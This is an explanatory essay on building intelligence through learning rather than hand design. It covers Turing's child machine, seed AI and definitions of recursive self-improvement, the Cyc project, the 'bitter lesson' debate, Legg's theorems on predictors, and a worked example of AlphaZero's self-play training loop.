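# Producing intelligence by self-improving learning instead of direct design

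## What does it mean to produce intelligence by a learning process?

An engineer can try to build an intelligent machine in two broad ways. She can work out what the machine must know and how it must reason, and write that as a program. Or she can write a simpler program that acquires the knowledge by learning. Current AI systems owe most of their ability to learning, but people still supply a great deal beforehand: the program, the material it learns from and some measure of success. How little people could supply, and how far the learning would then go, were already open questions in 1950.

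In that year the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then asked how anyone could write a program that would do well at it. He doubted that the job needed more than a billion binary digits of storage, half the capacity he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Turing himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at his rate for fifty years would produce

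$$60 \times 1{,}000 \times 365 \times 50 \approx 1.1 \times 10^9$$

digits, which is just about enough, provided that they took no days off and "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". "Some more expeditious method seems desirable", he concluded.

His alternative was to program the mind of a child and then educate it. He reasoned that an adult mind comes from an initial state, an education and other experience, so an engineer could build only the initial state. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, mostly blank sheets, and hoped to find "so little mechanism in the child brain" that a programmer could easily write something similar. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, put that at some fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, which is less than 1%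 of the 3,000 working years in the direct plan. Hall also preferred the child because adults can still learn, so anyone who programs an adult mind has to program its learning abilities too, and might as well write those first and let the machine learn the rest.

The sum makes the child machine look somewhat better than it should, because it leaves out the failed attempts. Turing did not expect a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to build one, teach it, see how well it learned, then try another. He likened this to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. His proposal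 therefore has an inner loop, in which a machine learns from its teacher, and an outer loop, in which people search for a machine that learns better.

A small starting program can still depend on a lot of human knowledge. Turing's child machine gets a long education, which he thought rewards and punishments alone could not provide. He argued that if the teacher can communicate only through them, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed their number, since each works like one answer in a game of Twenty Questions. Teaching a billion digits would therefore take at least a billion signals. For this reason, he also wanted the teacher to be able to give orders in a symbolic language. He left open how complex the child machine itself should be. It could be as simple as possible or have a complete system of logical inference built in.

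Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave artificial intelligence its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". Those features include learning, so the conjecture allows for Turing's plan, but it emphasizes description. Self-improvement is the fifth of their seven topics and gets three sentences. They expected a truly intelligent machine to carry out "activities which may best be described as self-improvement", and they mentioned that some schemes for this existed. In that wording, self-improvement is something an already intelligent machine does, whereas Turing wanted learning to make the machine intelligent in the first place.

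The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later called the self-improving machine "seed AI" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) defined it as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement, meaning improvements that help the system make further improvements. In the 2002 text he denied that seed AI was a way of "bootstrapping from an unintelligent core", although an encyclopedia entry at LessWrong, an online forum, describes a seed AI as beginning with minimal intelligence. He argued that a weak system can understand only small parts of itself, so at first the programmers would do nearly all the improving, and the system could work only on small components for which they had supplied a clear measure of success.

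A broader definition of the seed is more useful for comparing such different proposals: everything that people put in before improvement starts, including code, architecture (the way the system's parts connect), rules, data and goals. The improvement process repeatedly changes a system, tests or scores each change, and keeps the ones that do better. The product is the resulting system. In Turing's proposal, the child programme is part of the seed and the adult mind is the product. The teacher adds human knowledge while the process runs, so her lessons are not part of the seed, but they still count towards what people contributed.

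### Networks, training and reward

In most modern systems the thing that improves is a neural network, a mathematical function that engineers assemble from many small units. Each unit takes in some numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The output $y$ then goes to other units. The weights $w$ and offsets $b$ are the network's parameters, and large networks have many billions of them. These parameters determine almost everything about what the network does, so two networks with the same architecture but different parameters can do entirely different jobs.

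Training is the search for good parameter values. It usually starts from random numbers. The training program feeds the network an example, measures how wrong the output is, and works out for every parameter whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller. Then it moves all of them slightly in the helpful direction. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $E(\theta)$ for the error and $\eta$ for the size of the step, one round of the most common method is

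$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla E(\theta)$$

and training repeats it a very large number of times. A formula like this is a learning rule: a procedure that turns experience into changes in the parameters. Turing had already dealt with a puzzle about such machines, namely how a machine's rules can change if they describe completely how it will react. The complete rules stay fixed, he answered, while learning alters rules of a humbler sort that claim "only an ephemeral validity". In a neural network the update formula stays fixed and the parameters change.

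A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. It can write by predicting one piece after another. Researchers call it a base model if it has so far been trained only to predict human text. A base model is a very large seed, or starting point, for any further process because it carries traces of an enormous amount of human writing.

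Reinforcement learning needs no examples of the right answer. The system tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of self-improving robots, gives the example of a robot arm that gets 1 for a stable grasp and 0 otherwise. The robot's policy, usually a neural network, turns camera images and joint angles into the next movement. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely, which is nearly how Turing defined a reward signal in 1950. The verifier decides whether the grasp was stable. On a real robot, it may be a person, a hand-written check or another trained network, and its errors directly affect what the robot learns.

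Rewards often come late. A chess program may hear nothing until the game is over, fifty moves after its mistake. Many methods therefore also learn a value function $V(s)$, an estimate of how much future reward to expect from a situation $s$. After a move that leads from $s$ to $s'$ and brings an immediate reward $r$, a standard update is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

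where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and $\gamma$ how much later rewards count. Suppose that the program puts its chance of winning at 0.5, makes a move, and puts it at 0.7 in the new position. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and no reward yet, the old estimate rises to 0.52. The program has corrected one guess by means of another, before anyone has won. Specialists call this "bootstrapping", and in reinforcement learning the word means only this. It does not imply that a simple program is growing into an intelligent one.

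### What a process can improve

Improvement can reach different parts of a system:

- Its behaviour: the system gets better at a task, like the robot arm whose grasps begin to hold.
- Its tasks: the process changes what the system practises on, for instance by making the problems harder as the system gets better.
- Its learning rule: the process changes how experience alters the parameters, for instance by replacing the update formula with a better one.
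- The program that does the improving: the process rewrites whatever proposes and selects the changes, so that later changes come from a different source.

Success at one of these is poor evidence about the others. Luo and colleagues make this precise by giving each claim a comparison of its own. Let $J(L)$ be the score of a learner $L$ on a fixed test. Better behaviour means that the later learner scores higher, $J(L') > J(L)$. Now let $P$ be the learning procedure, which covers what experience to collect, how to judge it, what data to keep and how to update, so that it takes in both the choice of tasks and the learning rule. To show that a new procedure $P'$ is better, an experimenter must train the same starting learner $L_0$ with each, on equal budgets, and find that

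$$J(P'(L_0)) > J(P(L_0))$$

A robot that improves for a hundred rounds under one recipe passes the behaviour test every time, but the results don't show whether the recipe itself improved.

Luo and colleagues require two results from the improver, their name for the program that makes the improvements. First, what it has learned from earlier repairs must lead it to write better procedures for failures it has not met. Second, when the improved improver revises itself, its successor must perform better than both the version it came from and a revision made without the acquired knowledge. The second comparison is needed because a successful revision may be due to luck, or may be one the original improver could have found anyway. They found evidence for better behaviour and better procedures in the robot studies they reviewed, but no experiment that isolated a gain due to recursion.

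Other researchers use weaker definitions. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as any process in which an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the modifications and uses the revised system from then on. A system could meet that definition without becoming any better at modifying itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) requires that a modification the system keeps changes how it produces the next improvement. This is closer to Luo and colleagues' definition, but the change need not make the system better at improving itself. In a headline, "recursive self-improvement" may have any of these three meanings.

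### How small, how far and how fast

People who argue about self-improving machines often conflate three claims: that a small initial system can become capable, that it can keep improving without limit, and that each improvement makes further improvement faster. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

Turing's hope for the child machine concerns only how much is built in before learning starts. The usual example of starting with little is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules and from games against itself. Researchers describe such learning as tabula rasa, a blank slate, meaning that it starts without human examples or strategies for the task, although the rules, the network's architecture and the learning rule are still built in. AlphaZero's success does not show that it could go on to improve at anything else.

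Hall distinguished a machine that can build its equal from one that can improve without limit. If human beings are clever enough to build a machine as clever as themselves, that machine could build another at the same level, and so on for ever, without any of them being cleverer than the first. Unlimited improvement needs something more, and some researchers dismiss the idea as the "bootstrap fallacy". Recent work mostly does not address this dispute. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed external standard, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Those papers can show that a system gets closer to the standard, but they are weak evidence about what happens when a system also revises the standard.

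Acceleration is another separate matter, and Hall distinguished a machine's speed from its ability. He estimated that ten years of cheaper hardware would let a human-level program run a thousand times as fast. (This assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every year; at the eighteen months that Yudkowsky used, the factor is about a hundred.) The faster program would finish a college course in minutes, but its ability might have the same limits as before. Progress can also accelerate without any improvement in the improver. Yudkowsky pointed out that human knowledge grew exponentially while the human brain stayed essentially the same, because knowing more makes it easier to find out more. He called such processes weakly self-improving, and reserved "strongly self-improving" for those whose gains make the improver itself more intelligent.

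Turing's analogy with an atomic pile helps separate claims about the limits of self-improvement from claims about its speed. In a pile below the critical size, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, while in a larger pile the disturbance grows. Turing suggested that most human minds resemble the smaller pile, since an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, and he asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical". Suppose that each improvement to a system makes possible $r$ more of the same size. If $r$ is below 1, the process eventually stops, after a total of $1/(1-r)$ improvements including the first, which is two when $r$ is 0.5 and ten when $r$ is 0.9. If $r$ is exactly 1, improvement continues forever at a steady pace, and it accelerates only if $r$ is above 1. A system that starts from a small seed could have any of these values of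 $r$, and $r$ may well fall as the easy improvements run out.

Turing called this passage a recitation "tending to produce belief" and did not claim to have an argument. Yudkowsky was confident at first, but later came closer to Turing's caution. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he thought an extremely fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. By 2002 he wrote that nobody had any idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement was, or how fast progress would be beyond it.

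## Why is intelligence hard to write down directly?

In his estimate of 3,000 working years, Turing assumed that the programmers would know what to write. AI researchers learned how hard it is to work that out when they built expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this" and applies them to a case, such as a patient's symptoms. To get the rules, an engineer interviewed the specialist, wrote down the answers, ran the program on test cases and went back to ask about its mistakes. This took so much skilled labour that researchers called it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

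The finished programs were also fragile. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) quoted a complaint by John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth project, that expert systems lack common sense, are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers planned, and usually do not detect their own limits. The paper attributed both the fragility and the bottleneck to the programs' lack of general knowledge. A doctor whose specialist knowledge fails her can fall back on general knowledge, or on an analogy with something quite different, such as treating an infection as an enemy to contain, but an expert system can do neither. People also learn most new things by noting how they differ from something familiar, while a program with little knowledge needs someone to spell out each new rule in full.

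### Cyc

In a WIRED interview, *CYC-O* (1994), Douglas Lenat recalled noticing around 1983 that nearly every branch of AI had run into the same obstacle, a lack of common sense. Late in 1984 he left a professorship at Stanford to supply the missing knowledge by hand. He called his project Cyc, from "encyclopedia", and his team started from encyclopedia articles, mostly to find what the articles leave out.

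One example from Lenat and colleagues is: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader assumes that Wellington was still alive and heard the news. To infer this, a program must be given the facts that people react only to events they are aware of, that news of famous people travels, that enemies take an interest in each other, and that European countries were in regular contact. It may also need an explanation of why people pass news on. To provide one, Lenat and colleagues ended up writing a tree of human goals, with self-preservation near the top and curiosity further down.

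They expected this extra work to shrink. In 1985 a typical article required dozens of new common-sense entries, and they guessed that the number would fall to one for every ten articles after the first few thousand. They estimated that entering a one-volume encyclopedia, with about 30,000 articles mostly a paragraph long, would take about 150 person-years at a paragraph a day. The *Britannica* has nine times as many articles, each about five times as long, so it would take about 6,750 person-years at the same rate, more than twice Turing's estimate for a whole mind.

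However, the team planned to write only part of the knowledge by hand. Lenat (1995) explained in *CYC* that programs need common sense before they can acquire more of it by reading or learning, so people would have to write the first million or so axioms, or basic statements, themselves. From the mid-1990s, the program was to acquire much of the rest by reading and learning. Cyc therefore differed from Turing's child machine mainly in how much people would put in at the start. By 1995 the team had its million axioms, after about a hundred person-years of work. One is that you have to be awake to eat. Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table.

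By 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of assertions and had taken 2,000 person-years of work, according to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023). The paper describes how the staff found unstated knowledge. They would take a sentence like "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and ask how readers know that the head is the horse's. Readers know that horses have heads and barns do not. The staff would then generalise this as far as it stayed usually true (animals have heads) and add related facts: an animal has only one head, two horses do not share one, and a horse keeps the same head for life. A good generalisation could save a lot of work. The 10,000 most common kinds of living thing make about a hundred million pairs, and for each pair Cyc had to be able to tell whether one animal could be both. The staff covered them all by loading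 the Linnaean classification and adding one rule: assume that two groups do not overlap unless one contains the other.

In experiments with larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and the chains of reporting grew longer, so Turing's multiplication of workers by years does not hold for such teams. Using the knowledge was also difficult, because Cyc needed a very rich logical language to express the things people say to each other, and general-purpose reasoning in such a language is extremely slow. Lenat admitted in a footnote that Cyc's general theorem prover had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, so the team had quietly switched it off. Cyc instead uses more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each suited to some type of problem, such as balancing a chemical equation.

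Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc answers a huge range of common-sense questions almost instantly and can list every step and source behind an answer. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a company called Lucid was bringing Cyc to market, and Lenat gave its "doneness" as part of the reason. But Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), which puts the project's cost at $200 million, concludes that the program never started to learn for itself, the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting. Liu also complains of the company's secrecy, so this conclusion rests more on a lack of public evidence than on a failed test. The favourable account is open to doubt too, because Lenat ran the company. By either account, the team wrote well over ten times as many axioms as it had once thought would be enough, and people were still checking every one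 by hand. Cyc did not fail for lack of effort, though a single project cannot show that nobody could write common sense down.

### What people know but cannot state

"You have to be awake to eat" is easy to write once someone thinks of it, but people can't put some other knowledge into words even when asked for it directly. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot say how. Lenat and Marcus allow that English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, and the original plan for Cyc left out perceptual knowledge such as visual scenes. The horse-and-barn method finds statements that people recognise as obvious when they read them, but nobody has such a statement about what makes a shape look like a cat.

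Experts can sometimes explain their thinking well. When Cyc reached a right answer too slowly, its staff showed the chain of reasoning to people who did the task quickly and asked how they avoided so many steps. The staff often turned the answer into a new specialised reasoner. So Polanyi's point applies much more to some subjects than to others, and is most convincing for perception and physical skill.

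Learning gets round the difficulty because people can label what they cannot explain. A woman who has no idea how she recognises cats can still sort ten thousand photographs into cats and other things, and a network can learn from the sorted photographs. The machine then has the ability although nobody ever stated the knowledge. (Its way of recognising a cat may be quite different from hers.)

### The bitter lesson

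Even where people can state their knowledge, building it into a program may be a mistake. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued this in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), drawing on seventy years of AI research. In his account, building in knowledge helps at first and is satisfying for researchers, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who took the opposite approach and relied on search and learning, two general methods that keep improving with more computation. He thought researchers make this mistake because they plan as if the amount of computation were fixed, when its price has fallen exponentially for decades.

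He gave four examples:

- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game.
- **Go.** The same thing happened twenty years later, when search combined with learning from self-play overtook programs that relied on human knowledge.
- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract.
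- **Vision.** Researchers used to tell programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Neural networks discarded nearly all of that and did much better.

The chess example is weaker evidence than the others. Sutton acknowledges that learning played little part in the 1997 program, so the match favours computation over human chess knowledge but is poor evidence about whether to write knowledge down or learn it. He also chose the examples himself and did not look for counterexamples. Still, the four examples come from quite different fields, and in each the researchers who lost had worked seriously on their approach for years.

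Sutton also claimed that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He wanted researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and to build in only the methods that can discover such things. He did not measure this complexity. Cyc is probably the best evidence for it, because its staff kept finding more to add.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied a week later that the human contribution had moved, not disappeared. His main example was convolution, the very idea that Sutton mentioned as one of the few things left in modern vision systems. In a convolutional layer each unit looks at a small patch of the picture, and all units use the same weights:

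$$y_{i,j} = f\Big(\sum_{k,l} w_{k,l}\,x_{i+k,\,j+l} + b\Big)$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is the brightness of the picture at row $i$ and column $j$. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the layer has nine weights, however large the picture. If every output unit instead had its own weight for every pixel, a picture of 100 by 100 pixels with one output unit per pixel would need 100 million weights. The layer can use so few because its designers already knew that a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the frame. Brooks thought that making a network learn this as well would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

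Brooks also described a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can judge colour under changing light. Engineers could collect and label enough pictures to teach this to a network, but he counted that as building knowledge in too. He called it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without human ingenuity.

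The transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, is another example. People decided that the network should process each word using the words around it, and that training should determine how much each of those words counts. This human design has been very successful, but it assumes less about its subject than convolution does, and engineers use much the same design for text, images and sound.

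Brooks is right that people never stop contributing, and everything he lists is part of the seed, but the contributions are not equivalent. Convolution can be stated in one line, while Cyc needed tens of millions of assertions and still didn't cover what cats look like. A commenter on Brooks's post described the skill as finding knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but not right ones. Sutton's lesson is a good warning against writing down the contents of a mind, but it is less convincing as advice to design nothing.

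Brooks had a separate objection about cost. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for a chip's computing power lengthening from one year towards twenty. Companies have since continued the trend that Sutton relied on by buying far more chips, at great expense.

### A theorem about predictors

Sutton's argument rests on history, which might have gone differently with cleverer programmers. A mathematical result would be harder to dispute. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, took a mathematical approach in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He studied prediction because an agent seeking future reward must predict which actions will bring it. Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, was already an ideal method in theory. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight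 to the shorter ones. It learns to predict any sequence that a program can generate, but no computer can carry it out. Legg asked whether a method that computers can run could be equally simple and general.

A predictor, in his definition, is a program $p$ that takes any finite string of 0s and 1s and outputs a guess at the next symbol. It learns a sequence $x_1x_2x_3\dots$ if all its guesses are right from some point on. In symbols, there must be a number $m$ such that

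$$p(x_1 \dots x_n) = x_{n+1} \quad \text{for all } n \ge m$$

The predictor may use as much time and memory as it likes and make any number of mistakes before $m$.

The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has very low complexity because a short program can print "01" forever. A million coin flips followed by endless zeros almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, since the program must encode the flips. The complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a fixed amount, so Legg's results hold up to a constant, written $c$ below.

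For any one computable sequence there is an easy predictor, which simply contains the program that generates it. Trouble starts when one predictor has to learn many sequences. Take the rule "the next symbol repeats the last", with 0 as the guess before anything has appeared. To make it fail, always choose the symbol it did not guess:

| Symbols so far | Guess | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
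| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule is wrong every time on one of the simplest patterns. A programmer could switch to the opposite rule, "the next symbol differs from the last", but that fails on 1, 1, 1, 1. She could also combine the two by having the program use whichever rule has made fewer mistakes so far, with ties going to repetition. The same construction then gives 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and so on, and the combined predictor also gets every symbol wrong.

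This works for any predictor $p$. Define a sequence $\omega$ by

$$x_{n+1} = 1 - p(x_1 \dots x_n)$$

and $p$ never makes a correct guess. To generate $\omega$, a program needs only a copy of $p$ and a few instructions that run it and reverse its answer. Therefore

$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c$$

and every predictor fails completely on some sequence that is barely more complex than itself. Hall used the same idea to explain why no computer can run Solomonoff's method: if one could, the machine would have to outwit itself. Random guessing does not help either. The generating program can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess each symbol and choose the less likely one, and then the predictor does no better than a coin.

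Legg's main theorem takes two more steps. Suppose that $p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. It does not learn its own $\omega$, so the complexity of $\omega$ must be greater than $n$. Combining this with the inequality above gives

$$n < K(\omega) \le K(p) + c \quad\text{and so}\quad K(p) > n - c$$

A predictor that learns everything up to a high level of complexity must itself be about that complex.

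Such predictors do exist, and Legg described one. Let $h$ be the number of programs of length $n$ or less that go on producing symbols for ever. The predictor stores $h$, runs all the programs side by side until $h$ of them have produced enough symbols, and takes its guess from one that matches the data. Eventually it learns every sequence up to complexity $n$. Nearly all its length goes into storing $h$, which takes about $n$ bits. Those bits let the predictor tell which programs will go on for ever, which no general method can work out, but they contain no facts about horses or cats.

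### Why nobody could prove it

Legg showed that there is also a limit to finding very general predictors by mathematics and proving that they work. His argument applies to any system of axioms that can express the statement "$p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$" and never proves a false one. Given such a system, a program can go through all possible proofs in order, stopping at the first proof of such a statement for a given $n$ and outputting the predictor $p$ that the proof is about.

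This search program is short. It contains the axioms, the instructions for checking proofs, and the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write (about 10 bits for a thousand and 20 for a million). If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of $p$, but by the main theorem, every description of $p$ is at least about $n$ bits long. For large $n$ this is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds, and no proof exists for any predictor at that level, including the ones that work.

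Legg estimated that, for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language, the limit comes when $n$ is on the order of 1,000. A thousand bits is roughly two lines of ordinary text, so the limit matters in practice. He concluded that beyond some point the development of very general predictors must become mainly experimental. But experiments cannot replace the missing proof, because learning a sequence means predicting all its later symbols correctly, and no finite test can check them all.

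### How much this rules out

The predictors in Legg's main theorem are learners, so the theorem does not prove that people cannot write intelligence and must let machines learn it. It limits how short a predictor's program can be before it has seen any data. The theorem therefore applies to Turing's child machine, and on the face of it counts against a simple one.

This result is less discouraging than it looks because the requirement is so severe. To count as general, a predictor must learn every sequence up to the complexity limit, including one built from a copy of the predictor to defeat it. Few things in nature are built to defeat a particular predictor, although a clever opponent comes close. A predictor that doesn't have to learn every such sequence can learn some that are far more complex than itself. For example, "Always guess 0" learns the sequence of a million coin flips followed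 by zeros, but makes about half a million mistakes first. Legg's definition still counts this as learning because it ignores how long learning takes. Legg suggested that a better theory would consider the speed of learning.

But Legg also proved that a single short predictor can learn every sequence that some program can generate, taking fewer than $2^n$ steps for the first $n$ symbols once $n$ is large enough. These include every sequence anyone could compute in practice, and many more. After $n$ symbols, the predictor runs every program of length up to $n$ for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, discards those whose output does not match the data, and takes its guess from the first that remains in a fixed order. Once $n$ is large enough, the programs it runs include a correct one, and any incorrect program earlier in the order is discarded as soon as it gets a symbol wrong.

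So the sequences that force a predictor to be long are ones nobody could ever compute very far, and an engineer doesn't need to predict them. With the limit at $2^n$, computing the first 300 symbols of such a sequence could take $2 \times 10^{90}$ steps.

She cannot use the short predictor either, because with $n = 100$ it needs about $2^{202}$ steps, or $6 \times 10^{60}$, for a single guess. A machine that performed $10^{18}$ steps a second would take around $10^{35}$ years. Legg pointed out that the main theorem still holds if complexity includes computing time as well as length, because reversing a predictor's guess takes almost no computation. The sequence that a fast predictor fails on is therefore also fast to compute, as 1, 0, 1, 0 is. A general predictor has to be long or need a lot of computation.

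A short learner can still be useful despite this. It could learn slowly, or it could quickly learn the kinds of things the world contains and fail on others. The human genome suggests that such learners are possible, because it is a fairly short description of something that grows into a person.

### Three senses of "hard to specify"

People who call intelligence hard to specify may mean that the specification is too long to write, that nobody can find it by introspection, or that nobody could prove it correct. Each of these difficulties can occur without the others. A telephone directory is long, but its contents are easy to find out. People can't tell by introspection what makes a face look familiar, however short the description might be. Legg's predictor for $n = 2{,}000$ might need only a few thousand bits, but an engineer who had the right program could not prove that it was right.

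The difference matters because learning helps with only two of the three. It saves people from writing a long specification, and examples can convey knowledge that people cannot reach by introspection. But the limits of proof apply equally to learned and handwritten programs, so Legg's unprovability theorem does not support an argument for learning.

A specification can also be short, clear and correct but of little use, because producing what it specifies takes too much computation. The rules of chess fit on a page and completely determine perfect play. A short program could find the best move by examining every possible continuation, but no computer could finish running it. Perfect play is still simple as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, which counts only the length of the program. (A newer measure, epiplexity, takes the observer's limited computing power into account.) The rules already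 contain all the information about the game, but a chess programmer still needs a way to do some useful part of the computation in advance and store the results in a form that a player can use during a game.

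## Can a system become expert without human examples?

A program can do part of this computation in advance by playing games against itself and keeping what it learns. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, tried this in the 1950s with a checkers program. It scored a position by multiplying features, such as one side's lead in pieces, by weights and adding up the results. It then looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and adjusted the weights to bring the first score closer to the later ones. The program became a reasonable amateur. Samuel had written the list of features himself, and the program could adjust their weights but could not add new features.

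In 1992 Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built the first version of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, without such a list. Its neural network received only the raw position and estimated the chance of winning, and training adjusted each estimate toward the next one. After about 300,000 games against itself, the program matched the best earlier programs, including one that Tesauro had trained on expert moves. He then added hand-written features, and later versions came close to the best human players.

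Chess was harder for self-taught programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) lists some earlier attempts. NeuroChess used 175 hand-made features and won only 13% of its games against GnuChess, an ordinary chess program. Meep started from random weights and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games, but its features were also hand-made.

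Go was harder still, with about 250 possible moves in a typical position and around $10^{170}$ legal positions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Its network had first learned from 30 million positions in human expert games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), and then improved through self-play. A year later, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting with only random parameters and the rules of Go. Its successor, AlphaZero, applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

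### The training loop

Both programs use a single network that takes a position $s$ and produces two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The list $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for every move, as a first guess about which moves are worth considering. The number $v$ estimates the game's outcome for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At the start, both outputs are useless because the parameters are random.

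The program does not simply play the most probable move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time. Each exploration, or simulation, starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not examined before. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to a running average for every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move $a$ with the highest score

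$$Q(a) + 1.25\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the move's average value so far, $P(a)$ is the network's probability for it, $N(a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, and $N$ is the total for all moves. The first part favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives this formula with an extra term that makes almost no difference in a short search.

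Moves that keep looking good collect the most visits. Dividing each move's visits by the total gives a new list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which is usually better than $\mathbf{p}$ because the search has looked at what happens next. The program picks its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result $z$. Every position in the game now has two training targets, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ for the probabilities and $z$ for the value. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

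$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term measures the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those from the search. The third, scaled by a small constant $c$, discourages very large parameters. The improved network then plays the next games. Its better predictions make the search stronger, which in turn produces better targets.

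### One position, worked through

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. To keep the example short, suppose every simulation through A returns a value of 0, every one through B returns 0.4, and every one through C returns −0.2. (In a real search, the values change as the search goes deeper.) An untried move has a value of 0.

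The first simulation tries A, the most probable move. The scores are then

$$A: \; 0 + 1.25 \times 0.5 \times \tfrac{\sqrt{1}}{2} \approx 0.31 \qquad B: \; 0 + 1.25 \times 0.3 \times \tfrac{\sqrt{1}}{1} \approx 0.38$$

and 0.25 for C, so the second simulation tries B. This returns 0.4, and B also gets the third and fourth simulations. By then the second part of the formula has grown for the neglected moves, so the fifth goes to A and the seventh to C, which does badly and gets no more. After twenty simulations the search has produced these numbers:

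| Move | Network's probability | Value found | Visits | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.0 | 5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.4 | 14 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.05 |

Suppose the network predicted a result of $v = 0.1$ and the player to move goes on to win. The first term of the loss is $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$. The second is about 1.10, and would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the targets exactly. One training step moves the probabilities only slightly toward the targets. But when a similar position comes up again, B starts with a probability above 0.3, and the search wastes fewer simulations before it gets to the better move.

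Nearly all the judgments in this process come from the network itself, which knew nothing at the start. The exceptions are finished games, whose results the rules settle exactly. The search finds these first in positions close to the end, and as training continues, the corrected estimates reach earlier and earlier positions. (How so much knowledge can come out of so little is a puzzle in its own right.)

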